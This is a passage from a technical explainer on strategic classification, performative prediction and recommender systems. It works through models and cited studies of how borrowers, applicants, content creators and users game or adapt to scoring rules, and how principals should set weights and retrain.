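Ball's running example has two measures, each equal to the borrower's quality plus an independent error. Quality and both errors have a variance of 1. The standard deviation of gaming ability is 1 on the first measure and up to 2 on the second.

| Arrangement | Weight on first measure | Weight on second measure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can game | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Lender sees both measures | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
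| Lender sees only the score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Lender commits to a rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

The company's formula underweights the second measure to discourage gaming where it does most harm, and overweights the first to compensate. If the lender could see both measures after borrowers had responded to this formula, it would give them weights of about 0.335 and 0.289. But it sees only the total, which is right on average at every score, so it can do no better than accept the score as it is. A lender with full commitment doesn't need to compensate and can reduce both weights.

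Withholding the detail doesn't help with a single measure, because a lender that knows the formula can work back from a linear score to the measure. It also doesn't help when gaming reduces the information in every measure by the same proportion. In other cases it helps, but in this example it removes only about 1 per cent of the extra error that gaming causes, compared with about 5 per cent under full commitment. Most of the remaining error would exist without gaming, because both measures are noisy.

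Adding random noise to the score would not deter gaming in this model. Borrowers care about the average decision, so noise would make decisions less accurate without changing borrowers' incentives. Ball notes that random weights could discourage gaming if borrowers disliked risk.

In Ball's model, borrowers know the formula and only the lender lacks detail. Hiding the formula from borrowers helps if it makes gaming less worthwhile for everyone by the same amount. But if borrowers form different beliefs about the formula, their responses may differ more, and those differences make scores less informative. Partial disclosure may be better than full disclosure or secrecy. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) show that a principal making pass-or-fail decisions can sometimes gain accuracy by revealing true but incomplete information about its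 rule. That information can be enough for qualified agents to adjust and pass, but not for unqualified ones.

### When gaming ability goes with quality

The calculations for a single score assumed that gaming ability is unrelated to quality. In admissions it probably isn't, since a richer family can pay for both a better school and a better tutor. Frankel and Kartik allow for any correlation, *ρ*, between the two. The mean squared error then becomes

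(1 − *β*)² + *kβ*⁴ − 2*ρ*√*k* *β*²(1 − *β*).

With *k* = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the university's lowest achievable error is about 0.15, half of what it was with no correlation. Tutoring tends to raise the scores of applicants who were already ahead, so it distorts the ranking less. With a correlation of −0.5, the lowest error is about 0.43.

A negative correlation between quality and gaming ability is plausible on a shopping site, where sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. Such a correlation can also make commitment much more valuable. Suppose it is very close to −1 and the standard deviation of gaming ability is just over a quarter of that of quality. If the site gives ratings a weight of 2, gaming roughly halves the differences between sellers' ratings and the weight doubles them again, so the site's assessments are almost perfect. That weight isn't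 stable, because a line fitted to the compressed ratings has a slope slightly above 2. The only stable weight is close to 4, where bad sellers' gaming hides nearly all the differences in quality and the site does hardly better than if it ignored the ratings. Such a strong correlation must be rare, but the example shows that commitment can bring much larger gains than the modest ones in the independent case.

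In all of these cases, the ungamed score was a perfect measure of quality, so gaming could only remove information. If the ungamed score is noisy, gaming can add information. Suppose luck affects the score as much as quality does, and each applicant's gaming ability equals her quality. The score is then (1 + *β*)*q* plus luck. When the weight *β* is zero, quality accounts for half of the variation in scores. When it is 1, quality accounts for four-fifths, because better applicants add more points. The extra points are still gaming, since they make nobody a better student, but they help the university identify the better students. Michael Spence's 1973 model of education as a signal works on a similar principle. Frankel and Kartik note that when high-quality agents find the signaling action easier and agents differ in no other way, the principal can infer quality perfectly.

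A principal may also value gaming ability for its own sake. An employee who can make a report look better than the work behind it may be useful in a sales team. Frankel and Kartik suppose that the principal wants to predict a weighted average of *q* and *g*, which are again independent. If gaming ability makes up less than about 38 per cent of that average, the principal should still use the measure less than the stable rule would. Above 38 per cent it should use it more, because stronger incentives make the differences in gaming ability easier to see. (The figure depends on how easily agents can move the measure. It is 38 per cent when *x* = *q* + *βg*, and higher when each unit of gaming ability moves the score further.)

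If preparing for the test teaches applicants something, the university has a reason besides prediction to raise the weight, and the best weight could be above the stable one. If the university also cares about the evenings applicants lose to useless drill, that is a reason to lower the weight even further. The burden of gaming on applicants rises with the square of the weight, so moving from 0.68 to 0.59 already reduces it by about a quarter.

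The restriction to linear rules matters too. Ball constructs a rule that gives agents a very bad decision unless their measure equals one of two exact values. When the values are very far apart, the extra effort needed to reach the farther one outweighs the reward, so nearly all agents choose whichever is closer to their natural score. The principal therefore learns whether each agent is above or below average, almost regardless of gaming ability. If quality has a normal distribution, this leaves an error of about 0.36, compared with 0.57 for the best linear rule at *k* = 10. Ball doesn't consider the rule realistic. It requires agents to control their scores perfectly, the principal to measure them without error, and everyone to take part even though reaching either value could take enormous effort.

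## What happens when the principal retrains on gamed data

At the stable weight of about 0.68, a university could refit its rule every year and never change it. It may not get there, though, because each refit uses scores from applicants who prepared for the previous weight. If this year's weight is *β*, the weight that best fits this year's scores is

*β*′ = 1/(1 + *kβ*²),

where *k* is again the variance of gaming ability divided by the variance of quality. Suppose the university adopts *β*′ next year, the next applicants respond to it in full, and the university refits again.

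With *k* = 1 and a starting weight of 1, the weights run 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73, and settle near 0.68. Every refit overshoots, but each miss is only about two-thirds as large as the one before. With *k* = 10, the overshooting doesn't die down:

| Year | Weight | Error expected from last year's scores | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 7.29 |
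| 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

The weight ends up alternating between about 0.89 and 0.11. When the weight is high, applicants game heavily and the scores predict little, so the university cuts the weight. Applicants then have almost no reason to game, the next scores look trustworthy, and the university raises the weight again. The error averages 3.5 over the cycle, compared with 1 if the university ignored the test. This happens even though the university always chooses the best weight for the scores it has.

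Near the stable weight *β*\*, the size of a small deviation is multiplied by 2(1 − *β*\*) each round, so the loop settles only if *β*\* is above a half, which requires *k* below 4. When *k* is above 4, the loop cycles between two weights that add up to 1 and multiply to 1/*k*.

The university could avoid the cycle by moving only halfway to each new estimate. At *k* = 10, its weights would then be 1, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.39, and stay there. Refitting on all past years together, with equal numbers from each, also avoids the cycle, but the weight takes longer to settle because the first year's heavily gamed scores stay in the data. It would go 1, 0.09, 0.17, 0.22, 0.27, 0.30, and then rise slowly to 0.39.

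### When retraining converges

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general theory of such loops. Each rule *θ* produces its own distribution of data, D(*θ*), and the principal's loss depends on both the rule and the data. A stable rule is, as before, the best fit to the data it produces. An optimal rule has the lowest loss when each rule is judged on the data it would produce, so it is the rule to commit to in the Stackelberg game. For the university at *k* = 1, the optimal rule was the weight of 0.59.

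Their main theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a single stable rule if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. (This *β* has nothing to do with the university's weight.) The three symbols measure different things:

- *ε* is the sensitivity of the data to the rule. If two rules are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce differ by at most *εd*, where the difference between two datasets is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the cases in one to turn it into the other.
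- *β* limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of the rule, can change when a data point changes by one unit.
- *γ* is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A large *γ* means that the data pin down the best rule firmly.

If two rules are a distance *d* apart, their data differ by at most *εd*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most *βεd*. Since the loss curves by at least *γ*, its lowest point moves by at most *βεd*/*γ*. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two rules by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this ratio is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same stable rule from every starting point. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds bring the rule about a thousand times closer to the stable one.

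Perdomo and colleagues also show that the condition cannot be weakened in general. For any *β* and *γ*, they construct a case with *ε* at or above *γ*/*β* in which retraining fails. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex (*γ* = 0), retraining can fail for arbitrarily small *ε*. A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), still states the theorem in this form and notes that the guarantee is lost if any of its assumptions is violated.

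Retraining can still converge without the guarantee. The theorem doesn't apply to the university, because its squared error is not strongly convex for an applicant with an exactly average score, who provides no information about the right weight. Its retraining still settles whenever *k* is below 4. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation of a lender, using data on 18,357 borrowers who could alter three of their ten recorded features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when *ε* was small and failed to converge when it was large. A gentler method, which takes one small step towards a better rule each round, also converged for small values of *ε*, although none of the values they tried met the condition for that method's guarantee.

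The simulation shows how the loop behaves if borrowers respond as the model assumes, but not how real borrowers respond, because only the starting data were real. Every simulated borrower made the same shift in response to a given rule, so none was better at gaming than another. Retraining could go wrong simply because the data kept changing.

If a small change in the principal's rule can make the response jump, there may be no stable rule. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the principal predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least a half and 1 if it is lower. No prediction matches the outcome it produces, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common wherever someone acts on a cut-off. For example, if a school gives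 extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level, outcomes can change abruptly at that level.

Even where a stable rule exists, finding it can be very hard once *ε* exceeds *γ*/*β*. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that the problem is among the hardest in a class with no known efficient general method. They avoid the search for a single rule by having the principal keep all the rules it has used and draw one at random for each new case. The agent responds to the rule drawn. If the principal chose those rules by a "no-regret" method, the mixture is close to stable, meaning that no fixed rule would have fitted the resulting data much better on average. The gap shrinks towards zero with more rounds, and the proof needs no assumption about how agents respond.

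Refitting on all past data is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex. In the example with the jump, starting from 1, its next predictions are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, ..., approaching the optimal prediction of 1/2. Refitting on only the latest round is not a no-regret method. In the university's two-year cycle, a constant weight of 0.2 would have had an error of 0.8 on the same scores, compared with the university's 3.5.

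No-regret methods compare the principal's rules with a fixed rule on the data that actually arrived. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) defines Stackelberg regret, which also accounts for how agents would have responded to the fixed rule. Neither standard is stricter in general. If a university with *k* = 1 always uses a weight of 0.68, no other fixed weight would have fitted its scores better, but it has some Stackelberg regret because announcing 0.59 would have given a lower error. Always using 0.59 leaves it with no Stackelberg regret, even though a weight of 0.74 would have fitted the resulting scores better. A principal can therefore reach a stable mixture and still be far from the best rule it could have announced.

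### Why a stable rule can still be a bad one

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable rules to echo chambers. The principal can check whether a rule is stable by refitting it and seeing whether it changes. It can't check this way whether the rule is optimal, because its data come from agents who responded to the current rule, and those data usually don't show what would happen under another.

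They split the loss from switching to a new rule into the new rule's loss on the existing data and the change in loss when the data shift in response. Ordinary training reduces only the loss on existing data. In the fifth year of the university's cycle, for example, the new weight has an error of 0.10 on the old scores, and the applicants' response adds another 6.5.

If agents respond only weakly, the stable rule can't be far from the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2*Lε*/*γ*, where *L* is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. This bound holds whether or not retraining converges, but it guarantees that the two rules are close only when *ε* is small compared with *γ*/*L*.

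A principal can also lower its loss by steering the outcomes, which isn't always desirable. The following loan example is adapted from Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin. Suppose 70 per cent of risky borrowers and 30 per cent of safe ones would default if the lender's predictions had no effect. The lender predicts a default rate of ½ + *θ* for risky borrowers and ½ − *θ* for safe ones, and charges more interest when the predicted rate is higher. Higher interest makes default more likely, so the risky borrowers' default rate rises by 0.2*θ* and the safe borrowers' rate falls by the same amount.

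The stable rule is *θ* = 0.25. The lender predicts that 75 per cent of risky borrowers will default, and 75 per cent do. The optimal rule, meaning only the one with the lowest mean squared error, is *θ* = 1/3. Under this rule, the lender predicts that 83 per cent will default, but 77 per cent do. The predictions are biased, but mean squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because the two groups' default rates move further apart, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict. If the lender's true reward is repayment, prediction error is a proxy, and the lender has reduced it partly by causing risky borrowers to default.

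### Outcomes for accepted agents only

So far the principal has learned the outcome for every agent. Lenders and universities usually learn it only for those they accept, a problem known as selective labels. The rule can still be unbiased. Suppose admission depends only on the test score, and the relationship between score and quality is a straight line. The university then doesn't favor better applicants among those with the same score, so a line fitted to the admitted students has the right slope on average.

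The correlation between scores and quality still falls when only admitted students are counted. At *k* = 1 and the stable weight, it is 0.83 across all applicants. If quality and gaming ability are normally distributed and the university admits the top half, it is 0.66 among admitted students. A university that compared these two figures might conclude that gaming had got worse and cut the weight, when the correlation is lower only because the second figure excludes rejected applicants.

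The bias becomes serious if the rule has the wrong functional form. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which nobody adapts. Every applicant would repay, but the lender's rule can only score two groups in opposite directions, and a single number *θ* sets how far apart the scores are. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, the best *θ* would be zero, which treats the groups alike. But if *θ* starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only the smaller group, which is 10 per cent of applicants. All of its members repay, which seems to confirm the rule, and refitting pushes *θ* as high as it can go.

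That lender has trouble because its rule can't express "everyone repays", and a better-specified rule would have avoided the problem. But most real rules are wrong in some cases, and a lender that sees only accepted applicants won't find out which ones.

Valdrighi and colleagues address this by putting upper and lower limits on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, then choosing the rule that does best in the worst case those limits allow. If retraining with full information would converge to a stable rule, this method stays within a fixed distance of that rule. The distance is smaller when the lender rejects fewer people and when the limits are tighter. The lender tightens the limits by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying and comparing each rejected applicant with the most similar ones it has accepted before.

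In a simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the method came closer to the stable rule than any other tested without full outcomes. A method that reuses data from earlier rules did almost no better than fitting to the latest accepted applicants. Reusing old data can dampen a cycle, but here it didn't supply the missing outcomes. Another method that tries to correct statistically for the missing applicants performed very badly, perhaps because it needs everyone to have some chance of acceptance and a strict cut-off gives many applicants none.

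The assumption about similar applicants requires a number for how quickly the chance of repaying can vary with an applicant's features. The lender can't learn this number from accepted applicants alone, but could estimate it by accepting a few people at random. The main simulation also assumes that an applicant with given features is equally likely to repay under any rule. Gaming breaks this assumption, since a score of 75 means less after coaching than before. Valdrighi and colleagues extend the method to allow for this, but the extension requires wider limits and makes outcomes from old rules less useful.

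### Decisions reused as outcomes

When outcomes are slow or expensive to collect, a principal may fill the gaps with its own model's judgements. Suppose the university has no course grades, so it records its own assessment of each applicant, *βx*, as the applicant's quality. Fitting a line to these records as a function of *x* gives a slope of exactly *β* with no error, so every weight is stable under retraining. At *k* = 10 and a weight of 1, the true error is 10, but the error measured against the records is zero.

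If half of the records contain real grades and the other half contain self-made outcomes, the refitted weight lands halfway between the old weight and the one that best fits the real grades. This has the same effect as moving halfway to each new estimate, so the cycle at *k* = 10 disappears and the weight settles at 0.39. The self-made outcomes stabilize the loop, but they also make the error look half as large as it is, with a measured error of about 0.30 and a true error of 0.61.

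Accept-or-reject decisions can make the rule drift instead. Suppose a lender accepts everyone above a cut-off and records them all as creditworthy, including some weak applicants who polished their applications until they just passed. A model retrained on those records will then give higher scores to applicants who share the polished applicants' other characteristics. Xie and Zhang (2024) study this kind of loop in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*. They find that agents become increasingly likely to receive a favourable decision as the model retrains on cases it has labelled itself, while the share who truly qualify may fall.

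Some of these retraining loops settle. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work by Taori and Hashimoto in which a model's feedback on its own data stays stable if its predictions remain calibrated, meaning that events predicted with 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. They also cite a proof by Bertrand and colleagues that generative models trained partly on their own output converge if the share of generated data is small enough. A principal can't confirm either condition from its own labels, so it needs at least some real outcomes to know whether these results apply.

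### How fast to update

Retraining more often gives a principal fresher data but also gives agents new rules to respond to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare two strategies, one that deploys the model after every small update and another that collects more data under each rule before replacing it. Frequent deployment works well if agents respond weakly. If they respond strongly, waiting tends to reach the stable rule faster, and it requires fewer deployments but more data. Waiting doesn't stop a cycle. The university at *k* = 10 would still alternate if it refitted every five years, because the cycle comes from moving all the way to the new estimate.

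Zrnic and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that how fast the principal and agents adapt relative to each other decides who leads the game. If a platform changes its rule once a year and sellers adjust every day, the platform has in effect committed to a rule and the sellers follow. If the platform refits every day and sellers adjust once a year, its rule is always the best fit to the sellers' current behavior. The sellers then lead, because the platform's next rule depends on what they choose. Zrnic and colleagues find that this reversal can benefit both sides in some standard settings.

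*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion about speed. In its model, many banks and borrowers gradually switch to whatever is working best for others like them. Banks can be moderate or strict. Good borrowers, who would repay anyway, can pay to strengthen their applications or do nothing. Bad borrowers can fake improvement or actually improve. Moderate banks can't detect faking, while strict banks reject fakers but also reject good borrowers who haven't strengthened their applications.

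When 85 per cent of borrowers are good, the model can end in either of two states. With a gain of 20 to the bank from a repaid loan, a loss of 50 from a default, a benefit of 50 to the borrower from a loan, and costs of 5 for real changes and 1 for faking, the average payoffs are:

| End state | Bank, per applicant | Good borrower | Bad borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict banks, good borrowers pay to adapt, bad borrowers fake | 17 | 45 | −1 |
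| Moderate banks, good borrowers do nothing, bad borrowers fake | 9.5 | 50 | 49 |

If banks and borrowers adapt at the same speed, 30 per cent of starting points lead to the moderate state, compared with 52 per cent if banks adapt five times as fast. Adapting faster therefore makes banks more likely to end up in the state they like least, although good borrowers are better off there.

The equations suggest why the speed at which banks adjust matters. Early on, many good borrowers haven't strengthened their applications, so strict banks lose business and the moderate approach spreads. Good borrowers keep learning to strengthen their applications until more than 90 per cent of banks are moderate, when doing so is no longer worthwhile. Fast banks are more likely to pass that point before enough good borrowers have learned. When banks adjust slowly, good borrowers have time to learn, and once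 enough of them have, being strict is profitable.

Couto and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Zrnic and colleagues because they model a whole population of competing decision-makers. Retraining also means something different in their model, where banks copy one of two policies from more successful rivals instead of fitting a rule to data. Neither model shows that fast or slow updating is better in general. Before using either as a guide, a principal would need to know how quickly its agents learn and whether its rivals are changing their rules too.

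### Fitting the response as well as the data

A principal that knows how agents will respond can avoid repeated retraining. Christopher Hennessy and Charles Goodhart take this approach in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). They consider a statistician who fits a model to data collected before anyone had a reason to manipulate them, then uses it on people who can manipulate their measures at a known cost.

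Penalised regression is a common way to stop a model from fitting noise. One version, ridge regression, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. When gaming has quadratic costs, people raise each measure in proportion to its coefficient, and the model multiplies that rise by the coefficient again, so each person's prediction is too high by an amount proportional to the same sum. A stronger penalty therefore reduces this bias, but a statistician who chooses the penalty in the usual way, by testing predictions on ungamed data held back from the fitting, will not detect the bias.

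Hennessy and Goodhart's solution is to test each candidate set of coefficients on the data as they would look after people had gamed those coefficients. The university would work out the optimal weight before any gaming occurs. At *k* = 1, it would announce 0.59 in the first year and keep it. Lucas recommended the same approach for economic policy.

It works only if the university knows the cost of gaming, *k*. If the university believes *k* is 1 when the true value is 10, it announces 0.59 and its error is 1.38, which is worse than if it had ignored the test.

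But the university can correct this mistake using the first year's results. It expected a line fitted to the new scores to have a slope of 0.74, but the slope is 0.22. Ordinary retraining would adopt 0.22 as the next weight. If the university instead takes into account that applicants were responding to a weight of 0.59, it can solve 0.22 = 1/(1 + *k* × 0.59²) for *k*, get about 10, and move straight to the best weight for that value, 0.32. If a different mix of applicants or a change in how the courses are graded also moved the slope, the university would get the wrong *k*, because this calculation attributes the whole change to gaming.

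## Recommendation: when engagement is the measure

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or songs each person sees on a platform. For each item it could show, it predicts how likely the user is to click, watch, like or reply, combines the predictions into a score, and shows the items with the highest scores. The user's response is then added to the training data. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

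The platform is the principal and engagement is its proxy. A platform that sells advertising may want engagement for its own sake, but it also needs people to find the service worth returning to. Engagement can be a poor measure of that even if nobody adapts to it. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. A post with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.3. A post that annoys people, with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a reply, scores 0.45 and ranks higher.

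Creators and users both adapt. Creators change what they make to get a high score. Users have no score to raise, but they change how they click and watch because they know it affects what they will see next.

### Creators who choose between quality and clickbait

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete to appear in recommendations. Each makes one item and chooses how much effort to put into quality, *q*, and into gaming, *g*, such as a sensational headline. Both raise engagement, but gaming takes less effort for the same gain. Users benefit from quality and lose from gaming, and they won't consume an item that leaves them worse off than doing something else. The platform shows the item with the highest engagement among those a user would accept.

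In a simple version, an item's engagement is *q* + *g*, it costs *q* + *γg* to make (with *γ* below 1), and the user's benefit is 1 + *q* − *g*, so an item that took no effort gives the user a benefit of 1. A place in the recommendations is worth 1 to a creator.

With two creators, neither can settle on one predictable item, because the other could beat it by doing slightly more. In equilibrium, each therefore varies its spending at random, with every amount between 0 and 1 equally likely. It games first, since that is the cheapest way to raise engagement, until the user's benefit falls to zero. More gaming alone would then drive the user away, so each further unit of gaming has to come with a unit of quality. On average, the item that the user sees looks like this:

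| Platform ranks by | Cost of gaming, *γ* | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Quality | any | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that users do better with random recommendations than with engagement ranking whenever all users tolerate gaming equally and would get some benefit from an effortless item. When the choice is random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so creators make none and the user keeps the benefit of 1. Under engagement ranking, competition among creators uses up that benefit. If effortless items are worth nothing to users, both rules leave users with zero.

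More surprisingly, quality falls as gaming takes more effort. Creators still have to game to compete, so they have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform could therefore raise quality by publishing its ranking formula, so that creators don't have to work out how to game it. But this could also make users worse off. In the table, when *γ* falls from 0.5 to 0, quality rises from 0.14 to 0.67, but the user's benefit drops from 0.08 to 0 because gaming rises by even more.

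If users differ in how much gaming they tolerate, engagement ranking can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Suppose *N* groups have very different levels of tolerance. A headline sensational enough to win one group puts off the less tolerant groups, and the platform can show the more tolerant groups something they prefer that gets even more engagement. Each creator therefore aims at roughly 1/*N* of the audience and invests accordingly. Average quality can fall to 1/*N* or less, compared with two-thirds under quality ranking, where creators still compete for everyone. With enough groups, Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which total engagement is lower too. A platform that cares only about advertising revenue could then have a reason to rank by quality, if it could measure quality.

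This result depends on differences between users. If they are all alike, engagement ranking always produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking. In a version of the model built around watch time, with two groups whose tolerances aren't too far apart, users can instead be better off under engagement ranking than under random recommendations.

In the model, more sensational items also tend to be better, because creators who game heavily must add quality to keep their audience. Immorlica and colleagues tested this prediction with survey data on tweets, using the author's anger to measure gaming and the number of favourites to measure quality. Angrier tweets did have more favourites, with a correlation of 0.13 in people's engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in their chronological feeds. This is weak support for the prediction, because favourites are themselves a form of engagement and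 anger could attract them without any extra quality. Many other emotions, including positive ones, also went with more favourites.

### Removing creators who exaggerate

Users in that model can judge an item before they consume it, whereas clickbait usually works because they can't. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) models creators who each have an item of fixed value, *μ*, and want as many clicks as possible. At the start, each creator chooses a description, which determines the share of users who click, *s*. In each round the platform shows one item and sees whether the user clicks. It gets a noisy reading of the item's value only after a click. This is a version of the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and finds out only about the ones it tries.

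The platform wants clicks on good items but dislikes descriptions that promise too much. One formula for its payoff is *sμ* − 5(*s* − *μ*)², where *s* is the click rate and *μ* is the item's value. The payoff is highest when the click rate is 1.1 times the item's value. For an item worth 0.8, the best click rate for the platform is 0.88, with a payoff of 0.67. If the creator exaggerates until everyone clicks, the payoff falls to 0.60.

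Even a platform that knew the value of every item couldn't prevent this just by choosing the best one. Suppose the best item is worth 0.8 and the next best 0.7. If the platform always shows the best item, its creator loses nothing by exaggerating. If the platform instead compares payoffs, which exaggeration lowers, the creator can still exaggerate fully, because the platform would get 0.60 from that item and at most 0.51 from the other. Competition would restrain the creator only if a rival's item were close enough in value to give the platform more than 0.60.

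The mechanism that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, UCB-S, adds a threat. It keeps a range of plausible figures for each item's click rate and another for its value, and both ranges narrow as data come in. In each round, it does the following:

1. It shows the item with the highest plausible value among the creators it hasn't removed.
2. It updates both ranges for that item.
3. It removes the creator permanently if every plausible click rate is too high, or every one too low, for every plausible value.

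If it has removed every creator, it picks at random from all of them. Over *T* rounds, a creator who uses the preferred click rate has at most a 1 in *T*² chance of being removed.

Exaggeration can take a while to detect. Suppose an item is worth 0.75 and everyone clicks on it, but the platform would prefer a click rate of about 0.83. Over a run of 50,000 rounds, if the data match the true averages, the mechanism needs about 3,100 showings before it can remove the creator. Creators who don't expect many showings can therefore exaggerate fairly freely. The best creators expect the most showings, so the platform learns more about them and they would lose more if removed.

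The guarantee compares the platform's total payoff with what it would get by showing the best item at its preferred click rate in every round. In every equilibrium among the creators, the shortfall grows no faster than √(*KT* log *T*), where *K* is the number of creators and *T* is the number of rounds. The bound on the average loss per round therefore roughly halves each time *T* quadruples. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that no mechanism can do much better in general, because the shortfall can grow at least as fast as √(*KT*).

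In a simulation, four creators with items worth between 0.675 and 0.75 gradually adjusted their descriptions after each run of 50,000 rounds. Under UCB-S, the creator with the best item settled near the preferred click rate, while the others exaggerated more the worse their items were. Under a standard bandit method, all four kept their click rates close to 1. UCB-S did worse than the standard method at first, because it removed exaggerating creators and ended up choosing at random, but it did much better once the creators had adapted.

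The mechanism relies on a measurement taken after the click that creators can't game. If that measurement is watch time, a creator could pad a video to keep people waiting for the part they came for, and watch time would become another gamed proxy. In the model, creators also cannot improve their items, and they choose their descriptions only once. Whether the mechanism works against creators who change their descriptions during a run is an open question. On a real platform, a removed creator might come back under another name. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention work on a related trick, where agents submit several copies of the same item. The algorithm in that work discourages copies by exploring each agent's items separately.

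### Users who train their feeds

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models the user's side of the problem as a repeated game. The platform announces how it will learn about a user and choose recommendations. The user then decides how to respond to each kind of item, and the platform updates its model of her based on her responses. A naive user clicks on whatever she likes at the time, while a strategic user clicks in the way that will get her the best recommendations in the long run.

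Suppose a film service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and its software sorts viewers into only three groups: horror fans, comedy fans and people who like everything. One viewer likes eight of the horror films and six of the comedies. If she clicks on all fourteen, the service treats her as someone who likes everything and shows her both genres equally, and she likes 70 per cent of what she sees. If she ignores the comedies, the service treats her as a horror fan and shows her almost only horror films, and she likes about 80 per cent of what she sees.

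The service gets more clicks this way too. Cen and colleagues prove that when a user and a platform want the same thing, strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's payoff under its current rule. The viewer's clicks and her enjoyment rise together, so this isn't gaming as defined earlier. The service would have no reason to suspect a problem with its data.

Suppose the service considers a new rule against showing violent and crude films, which happen to be all the horror films and the four comedies that she dislikes. In its data she never clicks on a comedy, so it predicts that she will stop clicking altogether. In fact, she would click on all six remaining comedies, because she would no longer have a reason to ignore them. The service might therefore reject a change that would benefit both sides. Showing her a few comedies at random beforehand wouldn't help, because she would ignore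 those too.

This is Lucas's objection applied to a single viewer. Cen and colleagues prove that these predictions can be badly wrong even when the new rule is almost identical to the old one, and even if the software can represent nearly any pattern of behaviour. Giving the software more types of viewer to choose from can also reduce the number of clicks the service gets. A new type may fit the viewer's selective clicking better but lead to recommendations she likes less, so she has to change her clicking again.

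The model assumes that users know exactly how the platform learns. This is a strong assumption, but users can change their behaviour without an accurate theory, as long as they believe that their clicks affect later recommendations.

### An experiment with a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people act on such beliefs. They built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657 of them. Half the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the researchers told the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Everyone then had two five-minute listening sessions. Before the second, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another third that it would give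 more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in the music couldn't explain differences between the groups.

Participants who heard that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard that listening time mattered. The group without information was in between. Compared with participants who didn't expect recommendations, those who did gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information.

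One result fits this explanation less well. If participants were trying to get better recommendations, the information about what counted should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations, but there was no clear sign of this in the experiment. Cen and colleagues suggest that people who wanted good recommendations fell back on habits from other services, where they assume that likes matter most. Some participants may also have used the like button more because the researchers had mentioned it, but that can't explain everything, since those who expected recommendations also made more use of controls that nobody had mentioned, such as pause.

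In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they do this on real platforms. Some ignore songs they like to avoid getting too many similar ones, and others keep separate accounts for different moods. People over 35 responded to the experiment about as much as younger people did.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems (2023)* argues instead that strategic behaviour by users is probably quite limited, because people have little attention to spare for it, and that it often consists of helping favourite creators. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that people change their behaviour when they have just been told what the algorithm uses. It doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use or how much this distorts a platform's data.

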